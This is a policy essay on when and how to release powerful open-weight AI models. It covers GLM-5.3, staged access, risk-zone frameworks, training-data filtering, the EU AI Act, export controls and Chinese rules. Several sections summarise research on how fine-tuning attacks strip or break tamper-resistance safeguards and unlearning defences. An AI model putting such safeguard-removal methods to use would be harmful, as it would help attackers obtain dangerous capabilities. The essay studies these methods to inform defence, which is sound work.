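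Both versions are built on the same base model, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a well-funded group could have tried to train similar skills into them. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 before its release would have needed to anticipate at least some of what Z.ai achieved two months later. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's expertise and computing power, but some states probably could.

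The licence adds one safeguard, a security review required only of organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such companies could reach many users, but they are also the easiest to find and the least likely to ignore abuse. The rule does not cover a small hosting company with careless checks.

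Linux-distros also has a two-week limit, which gives programmers time to fix one known flaw, but the partners had to use the same period to assess a general tool for finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Z.ai deserves credit for delaying, but without published results there is no way to tell whether the delay changed anything.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Thinking Machines compares the project to privately warning software makers about a flaw.

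The comparison is a good one, but linux-distros admits members under published criteria, whereas Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners. A linux-distros embargo also has a fixed end, while the value of Glasswing's head start depended on when a rival produced a similar model. By late September, Fasano and colleagues thought such models had arrived, and they named GLM-5.3 as one. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so defenders had about ten times as long as linux-distros allows.

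An open developer could run a similar programme by announcing when it will publish the weights and giving the maintainers of important software access until then. With a fixed date, maintainers would know how long they have, and users could be more confident that the model will become open. But the developer would have to be willing to miss the date if testing revealed a serious danger. A deadline for disclosing a software flaw makes sense because attackers may find the flaw anyway, but a deadline for releasing a model is riskier if nobody else can build it yet.

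### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed attempt so far at release rules for powerful open models. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

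The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release |

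The threshold for an open model should be lower than for a closed one with the same abilities, because filters and account blocks do not stop someone who has the weights. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use. GLM-5.3 is an obvious case, since it differed from GLM-5.2 only in its further training.

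The framework sets no numerical thresholds of its own and relies on "holistic judgment". Two honest developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose whichever zone suits it.

Tse and colleagues observe that the same ability may be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in a weaker one. But weights published on a hub reach every country at once. A hospital with no security staff faces the same attackers as a large bank, so a developer should judge the risk by how well the hospital can defend itself.

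It is also uncertain what would move a model from yellow to green. Staged access may reveal more about the danger, and defenders may patch some systems, but the model's abilities stay the same. Its trained safeguards might not last, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes estimates of the remaining risk more uncertain for open models. This would sometimes justify keeping a model in the yellow zone for much longer than two weeks.

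### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model cannot easily output information it was not trained on. This is the clearest example of a safeguard that has to come long before the release decision.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to find suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

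The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

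This is the best evidence so far for a lasting safeguard in an open model, but it has important limits. The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing knowledge. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker would still have to find the right document, which would hinder a novice more than a trained biologist.

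Casper and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics within a field or general tendencies such as toxicity. Thinking Machines suggests that biology may suit filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings and laboratory conditions, which a model cannot easily derive by reasoning if they are missing from its training data.

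Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. Moonshot made the most prominent attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin's report, removing cyberattack material from training cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That doubled the failure rate, but the model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Filtering was still worth doing if it had few drawbacks, although the scores don't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning.

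Developers also choose which skills to train into a model. Z.ai could have left exercises in finding vulnerabilities out of GLM-5.3's training, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders. Once the model had the skill, Z.ai could only publish the model, keep it closed or try to remove the skill, and removing a skill has proved difficult.

### Safeguards that attackers can remove

Researchers have tried many ways to make a finished model resist tampering. Some methods train the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Others disrupt the internal patterns it uses for dangerous topics, or train it to forget those topics, which is called unlearning.

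Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences against fine-tuning claim that they resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A few studies show why the results differ so much. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two leading defences and found that modest changes to the attack could break them. Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning mostly hid dangerous knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues report that their attack needed as few as ten examples, which were unrelated to the forbidden topic.

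Combining methods has not solved the problem so far. The main weakness of filtering alone is that the model can still use dangerous documents someone gives it. Casper and colleagues describe an unlearning technique that stopped a filtered model from doing this, but fine-tuning could remove that protection. Another proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures. This might mislead an attacker, but the errors may also spread to related subjects and mislead a doctor or student.

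More recently, researchers have tried to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the public release. If this worked, vetted defenders could have the complete model and everyone else a safer one. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

A safeguard that withstands a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may still stop people who don't know how to fine-tune, but only until someone else publishes a version without it. A developer should therefore base its release decision on what the model can do without these safeguards, and rely on filtering only as far as tests show it resists retraining.

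### Who should decide

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves what to release and when. They know their models best and can change their decisions quickly, but they gain from a release and bear little of the harm it may cause others.

Even well-meaning developers can make mistakes, and one mistake may be enough. Suppose ten developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is:

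1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group even when their own judgement favours acting. But giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem. If each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one blocked it. A majority vote would avoid most errors of both kinds if the developers' mistakes were independent and rivals voted honestly.

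Outside reviewers can correct a developer's bias. The four organisations that tested Inkling contributed specialist knowledge, but Thinking Machines still made the release decision. A developer that chooses its reviewers can avoid strict ones. Reviewers would be more useful if they could publish their conclusions and had full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues consider this access necessary for judging how a model behaves after tampering.

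Government institutes already do similar work, but often after release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model came out. Its findings on GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues cite, appeared on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. If CAISI could work as fast before a release, a delay of three or four weeks would give the developer such findings in time to act on them. A fixed limit on the delay, as on linux-distros, would keep a slow reviewer from blocking the model indefinitely. But developers may not want to give an unreleased model to a foreign government, so Z.ai might need a reviewer in China or another country that both sides trust.

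A community body could also decide. Debian's release team answers to the project's members and can delay a new version until it is ready. A collective model project such as BigScience could appoint a similar team and give some of the people at risk a say by reserving seats for outsiders, such as hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software. However, team members who had worked on a model for years would be under pressure to approve it, and the team would have no authority over other developers. Team members would also need the expertise and security clearance to judge secret evidence about weapons.

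### European duties

Only governments can bind developers that do not want advice. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not if their model has systemic risk.

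Tse and colleagues summarise the duties as evaluating the model, running adversarial tests, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

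Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they publish a model. The Act therefore relies on them to assess the risk properly beforehand, because a recall order can remove a model from official pages but not from private disks. Developers also find it harder to report incidents when they cannot see how people use their models.

Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it under the Act if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares thousands of hobbyists from rules meant for large companies. But removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that the person who does it will almost never reach the threshold, even though the result may be more dangerous than a model made with far more.

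Some supporters of open models object that even the existing duties favour rich companies, which can afford lawyers and specialist testers. This objection is much weaker while the threshold is high, because few organisations can pay for training on that scale. It would become stronger if cheaper training made dangerous abilities available well below the threshold and the EU lowered it in response.

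### Export controls

The United States has tried to control advanced AI through export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights, following a long-standing principle that export law does not cover information already available to the public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

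A rule against publishing weights would be far more intrusive. In a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones.

Developers could challenge such a rule as a restriction on speech, as programmers did with export controls on encryption in the 1990s. A court might treat weights differently from source code, since people cannot read them. The stronger objection is that an American rule would not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing, so users who wanted an open model could choose a Chinese one. The US would lose influence over the technology, while attackers would keep most of their options.

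Controls on processors avoid this difficulty because they can slow foreign training as well. In January 2025 the US also put Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu, on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence, but the company still published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The restrictions may have delayed the model or made it more expensive, but they did not give the US government a say in its release.

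### China's position

China has generally encouraged open models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the Chinese public, but they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A company may therefore need official review to host a chatbot for the Chinese public but not to publish the model's weights.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, has proposed stronger safety measures for open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people who download a model about its risks, and specify prohibited uses. This approach lets programmers keep sharing their work, and it may have encouraged Z.ai's delay. But the guidance does not require developers to withhold dangerous models, and warnings do little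 to stop people who intend harm.

A compulsory review could go further, in China or elsewhere, but the state would learn about a model's dangerous abilities before the public did. Governments do not always use such knowledge for defence. The US National Security Agency kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years and told Microsoft only when it feared its tool for exploiting the flaw had been stolen. The tool became public in April 2017, and the makers of NotPetya used it that June. A state reviewer would be easier to trust if the law separated it from the intelligence services, limited how long it could keep a finding secret, and required it to warn the people who could fix the problem.
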